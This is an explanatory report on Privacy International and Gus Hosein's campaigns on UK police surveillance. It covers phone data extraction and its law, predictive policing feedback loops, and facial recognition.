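# Gus Hosein and Privacy International on police technology and the surveillance industry

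## Who Gus Hosein is and how Privacy International approaches surveillance

Privacy International (PI) is a human rights charity in London. Its staff investigate how governments and companies gather data about people and campaign for legal limits on the practice. Gus Hosein has been its executive director since 2012. In Britain, much of PI's work concerns the police, who now use machines that copy the contents of phones, software that predicts crime, and cameras that match faces against a watchlist. PI also tracks the companies that sell this kind of equipment in Britain and abroad.

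The charity dates from 1990, according to Privacy International's *Briefing on the Data Protection Bill for Committee Stage* (2017). Hosein had worked there for about a decade before he took charge. When he joined its advisory board, the Oxford Internet Institute (2023) noted that he has a mathematics degree from the University of Waterloo and a University of London doctorate on technology regulation, and that he taught at the London School of Economics for over ten years. Privacy International's *Gus Hosein* lists his earlier subjects, including anti-terrorism policy, identity systems, the profiling of travellers and the collection of biometrics (fingerprints, face scans and other bodily measurements that identify a person). He has advised governments as well as opposed them. In March 2020 the UK government invited him onto the ethics board for its Covid-19 contact tracing app.

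One of those early campaigns shows how PI argues. In September 2004 the United States extended US-VISIT, a border programme that photographed and fingerprinted foreign visitors, to travellers who needed no visa. In *The enhanced US border surveillance system* (2004), PI, then directed by Simon Davies, objected that the programme put millions of people under surveillance to find a small number of suspects, and that officials would keep the data for 75 to 100 years. PI also pointed out that the data could be used for purposes ranging from counter-terrorism to immigration control and debt collection. Officials had interviewed some 3,000 Muslim and Arab immigrants after the attacks of September 2001, but a congressional study counted only 20 arrests, none of them on terrorism charges.

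Hosein worked on that campaign. In the Plutopia interview *Gus Hosein*, he recalled PI as "the only organization on the planet" to oppose US-VISIT. That is probably too strong, since PI's 2004 paper credits an outcry by legal and civil rights advocates for the programme's limited appeal process. PI's prediction that the practice would spread was more accurate. Hosein remembers the European Union as an ally against American fingerprinting, but the EU now takes biometrics at its own borders through its Entry/Exit System, which PI's *Technology Pill* podcast covered in July 2026.

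### The 2013 article

Hosein and Caroline Wilson Palow, then a legal officer at PI and now its legal director, set out their reasoning on newer surveillance tools in *Modern Safeguards for Modern Surveillance*, published in the Ohio State Law Journal in 2013. The paper begins with history. For much of the age of letters, telegrams and telephone calls, a state monopoly or a firm close to the state carried the messages, and governments hardly needed a law to make it cooperate. Deregulation and mobile phones brought in companies that lacked this relationship and wanted legal cover before they helped. Many of the resulting statutes date from the 1980s and 1990s and are largely similar across countries. They ban interception except by government agencies, set a procedure for authorising and overseeing it, and let the government order phone companies to assist.

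Such laws are designed around wiretaps, which have two limits. Someone has to listen to the calls, and agencies had to choose their targets because, Hosein and Palow write, they "didn't have enough ears to listen to enough conversations". Agencies also need a company to let them into its network, and the company may resist a demand or press for clearer rules, if only to protect itself from lawsuits. Hosein and Palow's central claim is that new equipment removes both limits, because software can sort more traffic than any staff could listen to and agencies can go straight to the phone, the airwaves or the cable.

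They divide the equipment into three classes:

- Offensive technologies are, in plain terms, hacking. The agency exploits a flaw in the software of a phone or computer and installs a program from a distance. It can then record keystrokes, search files and switch on the microphone or camera. Gamma International and Hacking Team were among the leading suppliers.
- Mobile phone surveillance commonly relies on the IMSI catcher, a portable device that imitates a phone mast. Phones in range connect to it and transmit their IMSI, a unique number that identifies the subscriber. Several devices together can locate each phone, and advanced models can intercept calls.
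- Mass monitoring happens on the network itself. Equipment on a fibre-optic cable copies the traffic, and software picks out particular speakers, languages, keywords or social circles. One supplier, Utimaco, advertised a capacity of 100,000 simultaneous targets.

Hosein and Palow put the risk of secrecy first. The target of an ordinary house search usually learns of it, but the owner of an infected phone does not, and no agency could easily notify everyone whose phone had connected to an IMSI catcher. The second risk is the loss of the phone company as an intermediary. If the police no longer need the company, the one outsider with a reason to ask for rules is no longer involved. On their own evidence, though, the company was never a very dependable check, since American carriers spent millions lobbying for immunity after they had cooperated. The remaining risk is overbreadth, which means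 collecting far more data than an investigation needs, most of it about people nobody suspects. An IMSI catcher at a demonstration can identify the whole crowd, which may deter people from going.

Legislatures had done little about any of this by 2013, so the authors looked to the courts, although courts are slow. The US Supreme Court first ruled on wiretapping in 1928, 52 years after Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone. But lower courts were already hearing cases. In April 2013 a federal court in Texas refused a warrant for software that would have searched a computer, turned on its camera and reported its location to the FBI. The agents had only an email address, so the program might have ended up on a machine in a library or an internet café. They also had not shown that the email provider couldn't identify the suspect. The same court had earlier refused to let drug agents use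 an IMSI catcher under the lenient rules for pen registers, which log the numbers dialled from a known line. A court in Arizona, however, upheld a warrant even though the government had not explained that its device would also pick up bystanders. It did so partly because the agents had deleted the bystanders' data.

Hosein and Palow want judges to apply fairly strict standards. They argue that police should need a warrant to hack a device, and that the warrant should identify the device, specify what police are looking for and limit what else they take. If police cannot identify the computer, the judge should refuse. Police should always need a warrant to use an IMSI catcher, and at a political rally even a warrant may not be enough. Hosein and Palow presume that mass monitoring to prevent crime violates the US Constitution, because it is not based on suspicion of any individual. On national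 security, they say only that courts should "tread carefully".

The argument about mass monitoring is the weakest. The authors assume that intercepting traffic in bulk counts as a "search" under the Constitution, and they concede that this is a large presumption. Orin Kerr, a law professor they cite throughout, had questioned whether the Constitution protects metadata, the record of who contacted whom and when.

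### From American law to the British tests

That dispute and much of the article's legal analysis matter much less in Britain. The analysis rests on the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, so the article discusses at length whether capturing a phone's IMSI is a search at all. British judges instead apply the European Convention on Human Rights through the Human Rights Act 1998, as Privacy International (2018) explained in a briefing on data protection law. Article 8 of the Convention protects private life but allows the state to interfere with it under certain conditions, so the argument moves quickly to whether the state can justify what it did.

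The article also leaves out much of what British police do. Hosein and Palow distinguish hacking from searching a phone that officers have already seized, and they do not discuss predictive software or facial recognition. Their complaint that legislatures have failed to act is also out of date, at least for Britain, where Parliament passed the Investigatory Powers Act in 2016. Their account of the technology and its risks applies more widely.

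PI relies on a set of human rights tests rather than the Fourth Amendment. A surveillance power must have a clear basis in law, with a public rule precise enough for people to know when the police may use it. It must be necessary, which means that the police need it for a lawful aim, such as solving a serious crime, and a less intrusive method would not work. It must also be proportionate, so that the intrusion is no greater than the aim justifies. Someone independent of the investigation, often a judge, should authorise its use beforehand, and an outside body should be able to inspect that use afterwards and hear complaints. Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, as quoted in Digital Watch's *Expert workshop on the right to privacy in the digital age*, contains much the same idea, barring "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with privacy.

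A measure can pass one of these tests and fail another. The Texas judge's question about the email provider was in effect about necessity, while PI's main objection to US-VISIT was about proportionality. In January 2025, Privacy International's *Prosecuted for Protesting* criticised the surveillance of demonstrations first on grounds of legality, arguing that authorities often deploy the technology in secret and without a clear legal basis.

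The police generally do have a lawful aim, and their case for new tools deserves consideration on that basis. They argue that officers must use technology because criminals do. Mark Rowley, the Metropolitan Police Commissioner, said in June 2026 that policing "will fail" if it cannot keep pace (Digital Journal, *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones*, 2026). Another aim is efficiency, since a machine can do in minutes what would take an officer days. The law scholar Gikay (2026) argues directly against the campaigners. He writes that they also opposed CCTV, which is now a standard tool for solving crimes, and that if the government had banned facial recognition when they asked, the Met would not have made the more than 900 arrests of wanted people that it credits to the technology in a single year.

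An arrest count of that size is evidence that a tool works. It does not show that the tool is necessary, because officers might have found some of those people by other means. Judging proportionality also requires knowing how many passers-by the cameras scanned. The two sides are closer on this than the rhetoric suggests, since Privacy International (2026) welcomed the government's plan for a new legal framework on police biometrics.

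### How PI works

PI needs facts to apply any of these tests, and police forces often do not publish them. Its work on phone extraction, which led to a report in 2018, began with a tip from the Bristol Cable, a news cooperative that had found references in police accounts to Cellebrite, a maker of phone-copying equipment. Camilla Graham Wood, a legal officer at PI, described what happened next in mySociety's *FOI helps reveal the new surveillance tools deployed by police* (2019). In January 2017 PI sent freedom of information requests to 43 police forces. When it sent a second round later that year, many forces called the request "vexatious", largely because PI had already asked them about other technologies. PI won, but only after asking each force for an internal review and then appealing to the Information Commissioner, who regulates both data protection and freedom of information.

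PI used the answers in its report and in approaches to three official bodies. It complained to the Information Commissioner that phone extraction broke data protection law, and that complaint was still open in late 2019. It also wrote to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner that the practice might amount to hacking or interception, and gave evidence to the Law Commission, which advises on law reform. In more cooperative work, Graham Wood spoke at police conferences, where officers wanted to know how to answer requests like PI's better.

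Private companies do not have to answer freedom of information requests, so PI's staff have gone to trade shows, collected sales brochures, and written to suppliers to ask what human rights checks they make on foreign customers. Hosein and Palow quote the brochures at length in their footnotes. PI gathers much of this material in its Surveillance Industry Index, a public database. It also worked with the research group Corporate Watch to profile ten companies whose military products now have civilian uses. PI published the profiles in November 2025 as *Investigating dual-use technology and the darker side of innovation*.

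PI sues when officials will not answer. According to Privacy International's *Surveillance Industry*, the tax and customs authority, HMRC, refused to say whether it was investigating exports of the spyware FinFisher, and the Administrative Court held its blanket refusals unlawful and "irrational". In 2020 PI won a broader ruling at the EU's Court of Justice. The court held that a law may not require the general and indiscriminate transfer of communications data to public agencies, according to *Privacy International* (2020), an analysis by HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute.

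Hosein is a claimant in a current case challenging a secret UK government order to Apple. He and the American civil liberties lawyer Ben Wizner joined PI and the campaign group Liberty in the challenge, according to Leigh Day's *UK Government's secret Apple data access order challenged by Privacy International* (2025). Such an order, called a technical capability notice, can require a company to remove encryption from its services. The government would neither confirm nor deny that it had issued one. On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about state surveillance, ordered the government to say whether it had. Privacy International's *Win! Tribunal orders UK Government to come clean about secret order* reports that officials had already admitted the order's existence to reporters and to the US government, and had offered no detailed evidence that disclosure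 would harm national security. The ruling concerns secrecy, and the challenge to the lawfulness of such orders continues.

In their 2013 article, Hosein and Palow expected companies to drop out of surveillance. The case also complicates that prediction, because strong encryption has sent the government back to the company, and Apple has brought its own claim. But Apple's response is roughly what they thought an intermediary would do.

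Lobbying takes up much of the rest. PI answers government consultations and briefs legislators, and in 2025 it gave Parliament evidence on AI.

### What Hosein has said in person

Hosein has said little under his own name about police technology since 2013. In *Gus Hosein on Privacy*, a long interview with Danaylov (2021), he defined privacy as "the ability to establish the conditions by which we are seen", and by which others understand us. This definition fits the concern about secrecy in the 2013 article, since people cannot set conditions for an observer they do not know about. He also wrote an opinion for the European Data Protection Law Review, which the journal announced in *EDPL 2/18 is out Now!* (2018). He hosts Privacy International's *Technology Pill Podcast*, whose guests have discussed Europol's unofficial computer systems and military uses of AI, though a host mostly asks questions.

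The developed positions on AI are Privacy International's (PI's), and they have shifted. In June 2024, *Generative AI won't take over the world, surveillance capitalism already has* asked whether the hype was fading and treated the business of profiting from personal data as the more pressing worry. By November 2026, PI thought new AI tools might change surveillance as much as the public's move onto an unencrypted internet did in the 1990s, a comparison it makes in *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*. The paper also criticises the British government for exempting its intelligence agencies from many of the rules it does make.

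## How police copy the contents of mobile phones

Mobile phone extraction means copying data from a phone with forensic equipment so that investigators can search and keep it. British police copy the phones of victims and witnesses as well as suspects. In a briefing for the House of Lords, JUSTICE (2021), a law reform charity, and ten other organisations including PI said that an average phone holds the equivalent of 35,000 A4 pages. Some phones hold more than 200,000 messages and 100,000 photographs. Much of this material concerns the people with whom the phone's owner has communicated.

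### From the property store to the stored copy

The most detailed official account of the process comes from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), whose investigators watched extractions at a number of forces. According to the ICO's *Mobile phone data extraction by police forces in England and Wales* (2020), officers first book the phone into a property store, like any other evidence. The officer in charge of the case then writes a request that summarises the case and specifies the data wanted. Forces differed on who had to approve the request and how senior that person should be. Once it is ready, staff take the phone out of the store and examine it at one of three levels:

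- Level 1 is a logical extraction. Staff connect the phone by cable to a computer, often a kiosk, which copies the live data available through the phone's own software, such as messages, contacts and photographs.
- Level 2 is a physical extraction. It makes a fuller copy of the phone's memory, which can include deleted files and other data that the owner cannot see.
- Level 3 is a full specialist examination, which may extend to the phone's physical components.

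Police can do simpler extractions at a self-service kiosk in a police station, at a regional hub or with a portable kit. Three main vendors supply the equipment, and their products work in similar ways. Police sometimes speak of a "full download", but the ICO considers the term misleading because the data they can extract depends on the phone's model, age, apps and updates. Apps also store login details, so whoever holds the phone may be able to open its owner's cloud accounts and copy data from a company's servers.

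After the extraction, staff record how far it succeeded and make a master copy and a working copy, usually on discs or USB drives. Investigators search the copy by name, date, phone number or keyword, and can use the results as evidence. At one force, if forensic staff did not find what the officer wanted, they would do a more complete download without asking for further authorisation.

In every case the ICO observed, the force intended to keep the whole extraction, including irrelevant data, citing its duty to retain evidence and the need to preserve the copy's integrity. A force might hold several copies on unconnected systems, so deleting one did not remove the rest. Some forces had not set up their kiosks to encrypt exported data, even though couriers carried the discs containing it. A year later, the ICO's *Mobile phone data extraction by police forces in England and Wales* (2021) reported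 that many forces did not know the nature and extent of the material they held.

This process leads to collateral intrusion, the taking of data about people who are not under investigation. In an example from the Metropolitan Police, a witness has one relevant photograph on a phone, but the kiosk cannot select it, so it copies every photograph, whoever is in them. The ICO found the same problem with text messages. An officer who needed the messages between two people over a particular period might have to copy every text on the phone, and some kiosks offered only a choice between all the standard text data and everything.

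The ICO found that the vendors' products could extract specific items, but that forces had installed simplified screens without this function. At those forces, at least, police took every photograph because of how they had set up the equipment, and they could have changed the setup.

### What PI found in 2018

PI published its findings in *Digital stop and search* in March 2018. Of the 47 forces it had questioned, 26 said they used extraction tools, and another eight had tried them or planned to. Secondary accounts disagree about how the other 13 answered, but those forces did not necessarily lack the tools. MSAB, a Swedish competitor of Cellebrite, claimed to supply 97% of forces. A vendor has an interest in giving a high figure, and a force may own a product it rarely uses. Still, only 55% of forces told PI they used the tools, so the answers probably understated how common the tools were.

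A review of 50 files in North Yorkshire found no evidence of authorisation in 25. This does not prove that nobody gave permission, but the force could not show that anyone had considered whether the extraction was necessary. This was only one force, but the ICO later found similar gaps elsewhere. The forces it visited did not routinely document necessity, proportionality or collateral intrusion, and the seriousness of the crime did not seem to affect how much data they took.

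PI also worried that self-service kiosks were making extraction routine for ordinary officers. Forensically trained staff carried out every extraction the ICO watched, but the ICO visited only a limited number of forces and understood that police were considering kiosks for front-line use. Police Scotland already planned to let officers browse phones on kiosks to decide which ones to send to specialists. That could save time and get phones back to their owners sooner, but it could also encourage officers to look through a phone without a particular line of enquiry.

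### Consent, seizure and warrants

Police can seize a suspect's phone under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 (PACE). Their powers over the phones of victims and witnesses were much less clear, and police disagreed about them. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2018), police said officers might be able to use PACE where, for example, a witness had filmed a murder and refused to cooperate. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates forces, later advised that seizing phones under PACE was not appropriate for victims and witnesses and that officers must have consent. Some forces told the ICO that they did not accept this reading of the law.

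PI argued that police should need a warrant to search a phone. If reading stored messages counted as interception, as PI had suggested, the stricter rules of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 would also apply. The ICO told forces to consider that question but did not settle it.

The ICO largely agreed with PI about consent. It distinguished between agreeing to hand over a phone and consenting, under data protection law, to what police then do with the data. Consent under that law must be free, specific and informed. Few people can remember everything on their phone, and nobody can consent on behalf of the friends whose messages are stored there. A victim who fears that refusing will end the case is not choosing freely, and may also be too traumatised to make an informed decision. People must also be able to withdraw consent, but police may have a legal duty to keep the evidence.

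The ICO therefore advised police to rely on strict necessity. An investigator must start from a reasonable line of enquiry and show that a less intrusive method would not work. This protects people other than the owner better than consent does, but it also means that the owner's agreement no longer makes the extraction lawful. The ICO insisted that police should still seek the owner's cooperation and should not treat the rule as a power to compel it. It was less clear about what should happen when a victim understands the request and still refuses.

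### The duty to the defence and the cost to victims

The best argument for broad extraction is that a message on a complainant's phone can prevent a wrongful conviction. Under the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996, police must pursue all reasonable lines of enquiry, including those that point away from the suspect, and prosecutors must disclose material that helps the defence. Officers told the ICO that they took more than they needed because defence lawyers might ask for it months later. The ICO accepted that a very narrow search could miss key evidence.

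Police came under particular pressure on this point after several prosecutions collapsed in 2017 and 2018. The best known was the rape trial of Liam Allan, which collapsed after messages emerged from the complainant's phone that undermined the case. The police had already downloaded those messages but failed to review and disclose them properly, so a larger download would not have helped. It might even have made the review harder, as forces often hold more data than anyone can read. In 2019 the inspectorate of the Crown Prosecution Service found that requests for phone examinations could take up to 11 months, and that about 40% of prosecutors' requests for data were disproportionate.

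Victims bear much of the burden of these requests. In their standard notice, police chiefs warned victims that if they refused, it might not be possible to continue the investigation or prosecution. Claire Waxman, the Victims' Commissioner for London, said that victims who resist the requests fear the case will collapse, while those who comply find their private material used to attack their credibility.

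The inspectorate's figures are good evidence for part of this, that requests for phones can end cases. In eight of the 45 cases it examined on this point, a lack of consent to access such material contributed to the decision to take no further action, even though the complainant was otherwise fully engaged. The further claim, that people do not report rape because they expect to lose their phone, is plausible, and the ICO thought there was a connection. It is harder to measure because those people never appear in a case file.

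### The Commissioner's reports and the Bater-James judgment

PI complained to the Information Commissioner in April 2018, and the ICO opened its investigation that August. Its June 2020 report made 13 recommendations, the most important being a statutory code to cover all mobile phone extraction. PI presented the report as support for its complaint in *Critical ICO report says the Police must stop taking data*. The report did support PI's criticisms of the inconsistent legal basis and the lack of safeguards, but it did not endorse PI's demand for warrants. The ICO instead recommended that a senior officer authorise each extraction and that police record the reasons.

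The Court of Appeal reached similar conclusions in Bater-James, also in 2020. It held that investigators need a good reason to look at a witness's digital material and that there is no presumption in favour of inspecting a complainant's phone. If they have a reason, they should first consider whether viewing particular messages or taking screenshots would be enough. Where there is a lot of data, they should search it in stages and involve the defendant in deciding how. If a witness refuses access, the trial judge must decide the consequences, considering the reasons for the refusal and whether the trial can still be fair.

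Meanwhile the Centre for Women's Justice had brought a judicial review for two women who had reported rape and objected to the download of all their data. The police chiefs settled the case and agreed to withdraw their training materials and replace the notice. The Attorney General and the College of Policing then issued new guidelines that put more emphasis on specific lines of enquiry. In June 2021 the ICO welcomed these changes but called the overall response fragmented. The police chiefs admitted that their interim notice did not meet all of the ICO's recommendations.

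### The 2022 Act and its code

The *Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022* covers how police extract information from the phones of victims and witnesses. Since 8 November 2022, an authorised person, usually a police officer, has been able to extract information from a device if a user has voluntarily provided it and agreed to the extraction. In a criminal investigation, the officer must reasonably believe that the information is relevant to a reasonable line of enquiry, and must be satisfied that the extraction is necessary and proportionate. A parent or guardian can agree on a child's behalf, but officers must first ask for the child's views where practicable. Officers can extract information without agreement if the user has died, or in some cases where a missing person, a child or an adult without capacity is in danger.

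If an officer thinks an extraction may take more than the necessary information, the Act also requires the officer to be satisfied that no other method would avoid this, or that any such method is not reasonably practicable. In the Met's example, an officer who needs one photograph should therefore consider asking the witness to send it before connecting the phone to a kiosk that copies them all. The rule's effect depends largely on what counts as practicable. Officers may find the test easy to meet if their force has bought equipment that cannot copy selectively.

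PI had made three main demands in 2018, and the Act goes furthest in meeting the one about informing people. Officers must give the user a written notice that says what information they want, why they want it and what they will do with it. The notice must also explain that the user may refuse and that refusal alone will not end the investigation, which reverses the message of the old police form. Officers must not apply undue pressure, and the user normally has to confirm agreement in writing. These rules do not apply to suspects whose phones police seize under other powers, and nobody has to notify the friends and relatives whose data is on the phone.

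The Act does not require the warrants PI wanted for extraction by agreement, and it expressly leaves existing powers to seize devices and obtain information unchanged. PI also wanted independent oversight in advance, but under the College of Policing's *Extraction of information from electronic devices* (2022), a police inspector decides whether to approve the extraction. This is an improvement on forensic staff setting their own tasks, but an inspector is a police officer and does not have a judge's independence.

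Officers must have regard to the accompanying code of practice. The Home Office's *Government response to Extraction of Information from electronic devices code of practice* notes that the code is admissible in evidence and that a court may act on a failure to comply. But the Home Office's *Extraction of information from electronic devices* (2022) confines the code to the new powers, so it does not govern the seizure and search of a suspect's phone. The ICO had criticised this limit in the Bill because it wanted one code for every extraction. It also warned that the new powers gave police a way around the protections the Investigatory Powers Act gives third parties.

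Privacy International's main objection, set out in its analysis of the Bill, was that the consent of victims and witnesses was not an appropriate basis for such far-reaching powers. The final Act partly addresses this by requiring the officer to establish necessity and proportionality as well as obtain agreement. It doesn't remove the imbalance between a police officer and someone who has just reported a rape. In *Extraction of Information from Electronic Devices* (2022), its response to the draft code, JUSTICE recalled that it had opposed the whole Act.

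### Whether PI's campaign led to the law

Privacy International's *Phone Data Extraction* claims that its campaign "led to the development" of this part of the legislation. In ITPro's *Advocacy groups say new police bill threatens individuals' data and privacy rights*, Ksenia Bakina, a legal officer at PI, said that PI's complaint to the ICO led to the critical report of 2020 and that the Bill was a response to that report.

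The first step is well supported, because the ICO names PI's complaint as one of the reasons for its investigation, alongside concerns from people whose phones police had examined. There is less support for the second step. The Home Office's *Circular 007/2022* links the new powers to commitments in the government's End-to-End Rape Review of 2021, and its summary does not mention PI. The courts and women's organisations had also intervened by then. PI credits pressure from "PI and others" for the amendments that strengthened the Bill, while the Victims' Commissioner's *New privacy safeguards* attributes them to that office's own extensive work.

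PI seems to have helped put the issue on the regulator's agenda before most politicians had noticed it, but concern about rape prosecutions probably did more to get a law passed. That would explain why the Act concentrates on victims and witnesses, while PI's complaint covered everyone whose phone the police might copy.

### Migrants' phones, online accounts and AI

In a more extreme case, immigration officers in 2020 seized the phones of all migrants who arrived by small boat, under a policy that the Home Office kept secret. Asylum seekers challenged the policy in the High Court, and PI intervened, making legal arguments without being a party to the claim. According to PI, the Home Office admitted that the blanket policy was unlawful, and referred itself to the Information Commissioner after the litigation had started. The court ruled against the Home Office in March 2022. The claimants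 deserve most of the credit, because the Home Office had already conceded the central point.

The department's rules became more formal after the ruling. The Home Office's *Digital devices seizure and retention and data extraction policy* (2022) sets out the powers and data protection duties of its criminal investigators when they seize suspects' devices, and a later version lists the ICO's report among its guidance. But the ruling did not end the practice for good, because the Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Act 2025 gives officers an express power to search irregular arrivals for electronic devices and copy information from them, where they suspect a link to people smuggling. This meets the objection that such searches lacked a legal basis, but whether each search is proportionate remains an open question.

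In 2021 the ICO foresaw that cloud storage would make the phone itself less important, and wanted police to apply the same tests to data stored elsewhere. In February 2025 the government introduced the Crime and Policing Bill, which proposed specific powers to take information from online accounts through a seized device. This can be more intrusive than copying what is on the phone, because an account can contain years of material that was never stored there.

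Software is also changing what police can do with the data they copy. By 2020 some forces were using analytical tools to search and visualise data from one or several phones. The ICO thought AI might eventually help with volumes of data too large for any officer to read, and in 2025 Cellebrite's evidence software gained a generative AI feature that summarises chat threads. Such tools could help defendants if they find messages that an overworked officer would miss. They also weaken a practical limit on extraction, which is the time it takes to read a phone's contents. A shortage of listeners once limited wiretaps in a similar way.

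The ICO was mainly concerned that police might merge the contents of phones with their other databases. It saw no force doing so in 2020, but noted that forces kept each phone's data on suspects, witnesses and bystanders together without labels. If they ran an analytical tool across many such copies, people who had only messaged a witness could turn up in an unrelated investigation. The 2022 Act requires officers to tell a volunteer how they will deal with the information, but its extraction provisions set no specific limits on the software they may use to search it.

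## From predictive policing to AI and facial recognition

British police also run software on the records they already hold. Predictive policing uses past data to score places or people for the likelihood of future crime. A place-based program divides a map into small areas and ranks them, and commanders send patrols to the highest-ranked areas. A person-based program scores named individuals, for example on how likely they are to reoffend, and officers use the score to decide whom to watch or visit.

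Either kind works as a loop in which the system turns recorded crime into a score, officers act on the score, and what they record becomes input for the next round. This is a problem because police records partly measure where the police have been. Officers may find drug offences that nobody would have reported, but only on the streets they patrol. They may also stop a person with a high score more often, and each stop can add an entry to that person's file.

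### The feedback loop in two districts

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modelled the place-based loop mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. They represented the police database as an urn of coloured balls, in which each ball is a recorded crime and its colour shows the district. Each day, the colour of a ball drawn at random determines where the officer goes. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

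Suppose two districts, North and South, have the same amount of crime, and a patrol in either one finds an offence on one visit in ten. Police used to patrol North more heavily, so the records show 60 offences there and 40 in South. The force now uses software to divide 100 patrols a week in proportion to the records. In the first week, the 60 patrols in North find about six offences and the 40 in South find about four. After ten weeks, the records show roughly 120 offences in North and 80 in South. The gap has doubled, and the software still attributes 60% of the crime to North.

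Chance can move that percentage up or down, particularly when the database is small. In the urn model, the long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution whose shape depends only on the starting counts, and it does not tend towards the correct figure of 50%. If the force instead sends every patrol to the top-ranked district, North gains ten records a week and South gains none, so after ten weeks the count is 160 to 40.

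A small real difference in crime can have the same effect even when the force divides its patrols in proportion. If officers find crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other, the model eventually sends every patrol to the second.

Ensign and colleagues also simulated PredPol, an American program that treats crimes rather like earthquakes with aftershocks. It estimates the crime rate in area $r$ at time $t$ as

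$$\lambda_r(t) = \mu_r + \sum_{t_i < t} \theta\omega e^{-\omega(t-t_i)}$$

Here $\mu_r$ is the area's background rate. Each earlier incident, at time $t_i$, raises the rate by an amount that depends on $\theta$ and fades at a speed set by $\omega$. The formula uses no data on race or income, so any bias must come from the incident records. In a simulation with drug crime data from Oakland, California, the busier of two districts should have received 56.7% of patrols. The urn model sent every patrol there, while PredPol's predictions varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the right share.

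The correction gives less weight to what officers find in a district the more often they patrol it. In the example, the force would keep each new North record with a probability of 40% and each South record with a probability of 60%. If officers find six incidents in North and four in South, each district then gains 2.4 records on average, and the shares move towards half each. With this change, the Oakland simulations produced about the right figure. The correction only works if some patrols keep visiting the lower-ranked district, because the force can't reweight incidents that officers never found.

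Crimes that residents report are less of a problem, because a burglary victim calls the police wherever the patrols are. Adding such reports reduced the error in the simulations but did not remove it. Ensign and colleagues assumed that reports match the true crime rate, but acknowledged that reporting varies by area and type of crime, and that their correction might then fail.

### Prediction in British forces

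In *Predictive Policing* (2019), Privacy International (PI) and Liberty argued that incomplete and biased data sends officers back to communities that are already over-policed. Kent Police had used PredPol for five years and wanted to build its own version. Durham Constabulary's Harm Assessment Risk Tool used data on family, housing and finances to score people's likelihood of reoffending, a practice PI and Liberty called "crude profiling". They also warned that people who know their area is a hot spot may change where they go and whom they meet.

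The explainer described the mechanism soundly but included no measurement of it in a British force. It was right that no statute dealt specifically with prediction, but its statement that no law or regulation covered these programs was too strong, because data protection and human rights law already applied to the police.

In 2019, Liberty's *Predictive policing* counted 14 forces that were using predictive policing tools, had used them or planned to. In February 2025, Amnesty International UK published *Automated Racism*, which found that at least 33 forces had used them. Of these, 32 had place-based tools and 11 had person-based ones. Under the Metropolitan Police's Violence Harm Assessment, intelligence reports can lead to a profile of someone who has never committed an offence. Essex Police's model of knife crime and violence uses data about people's associates, mental health and drug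 use.

Amnesty found no conclusive evidence that hotspot mapping in Essex had affected crime. It also reported that a West Midlands tool was wrong eight times out of ten, but that figure means little without a comparison. If a random guess would be right one time in a hundred, a tool that is right one time in five could still be useful, though it would be a poor basis for treating anyone in a flagged area as a suspect.

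The evidence that these tools cause racial disparities is weaker than Amnesty suggests. In the West Midlands in 2024, police stopped and searched 10.3 of every 1,000 Black people and 2.3 of every 1,000 white people, a ratio of about 4.5. The general figures Amnesty gives for the year to March 2023 have a similar ratio of about 4.2, so the local figures cannot show how much the software added to the disparity. They do mean that a program trained on stop-and-search records would start from very unequal data.

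The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) replied that forces have finite resources and that the public would expect them to focus on the areas with the most reported crime. It called hotspot patrols an effective deterrent and pointed to new guidance on data ethics, according to Computer Weekly's *UK police forces ‘supercharging racism’ with predictive policing*. This is a reasonable defence of maps that use victims' reports, the data least exposed to the feedback loop, but it does not address the criticism of person-based tools that use police intelligence.

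A House of Lords committee had already warned in 2022 of a "vicious circle" in which heavier patrols raise the recorded crime rate, but the government largely rejected its recommendations. The EU has since banned predictive systems that target individuals but not those that target places. That distinction is hard to justify from the mathematics alone, because the feedback loop that Ensign and colleagues analysed is place-based. However, a score attached to a named person threatens the presumption of innocence more directly.

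Data quality is another problem. *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted* (Wilding and Burgess, 2026) examined Avon and Somerset Police. Since 2016 the force and Bristol City Council have run the Think Family Database, which holds records on nearly half a million people. It has included police intelligence, housing status, mental health records and teenage pregnancies, and for years few of the people in it knew it existed.

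Prediction is now one of many police uses of AI. Cardoso (2026) noted in *Police use of AI*, written for Liberty, that researchers have mapped more than 70 AI tools in use across England and Wales. The NPCC's *New £115m AI centre for policing will help catch more criminals quicker* describes Police.AI, a national centre that will test tools and offer approved ones to all 43 forces. The police chiefs expect it to speed up investigations and free officers from desk work. Central testing could catch a bad tool before it spreads, but a flaw the centre misses could reach every force.

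### How facial recognition works

Facial recognition software finds a face in an image from a camera or a file and converts it into a template, a list of numbers that represents the face's features. It compares this template with stored ones and gives each pair a similarity score. If a score passes a threshold, the system produces an alert or a possible match, and an officer decides whether the two pictures show the same person and what to do next.

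At a higher threshold, a given system makes fewer false matches but misses more people on the watchlist. Suppose 10,000 people walk past a camera and ten of them are on the watchlist. At a low threshold, the system might find nine of the ten but also flag 20 strangers. At a higher one, it might flag only two strangers but find seven of the ten. The same threshold can also produce more false matches in one ethnic group than another, so an average error rate may hide a serious disparity.

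Police use the technology in three ways:

- Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist in real time. Forces scanned nearly 5 million faces in a year, about double the previous figure, as Wilding and Boffey, in *Live facial recognition cameras may become ‘commonplace’ as police use soars*, reported in May 2025.
- Retrospective facial recognition compares a stored image, perhaps from CCTV or social media, with a database after the event. Police make more than 25,000 such searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds over 19 million custody images, according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*.
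- Handheld or "operator-initiated" recognition lets an officer scan the face of a particular person on the street. The Metropolitan Police was trialling it with 100 officers in November 2026. Big Brother Watch (2026), a civil liberties group, objected that officers can scan people without their consent.

Live use affects the most bystanders, because the camera has to scan everyone to find a few. A retrospective search usually starts from a suspected crime, but it can compare a suspect's face with those of millions of people without their knowledge. The handheld version scans fewer people, though the officer's choice of whom to scan may repeat the disparities found in stop and search.

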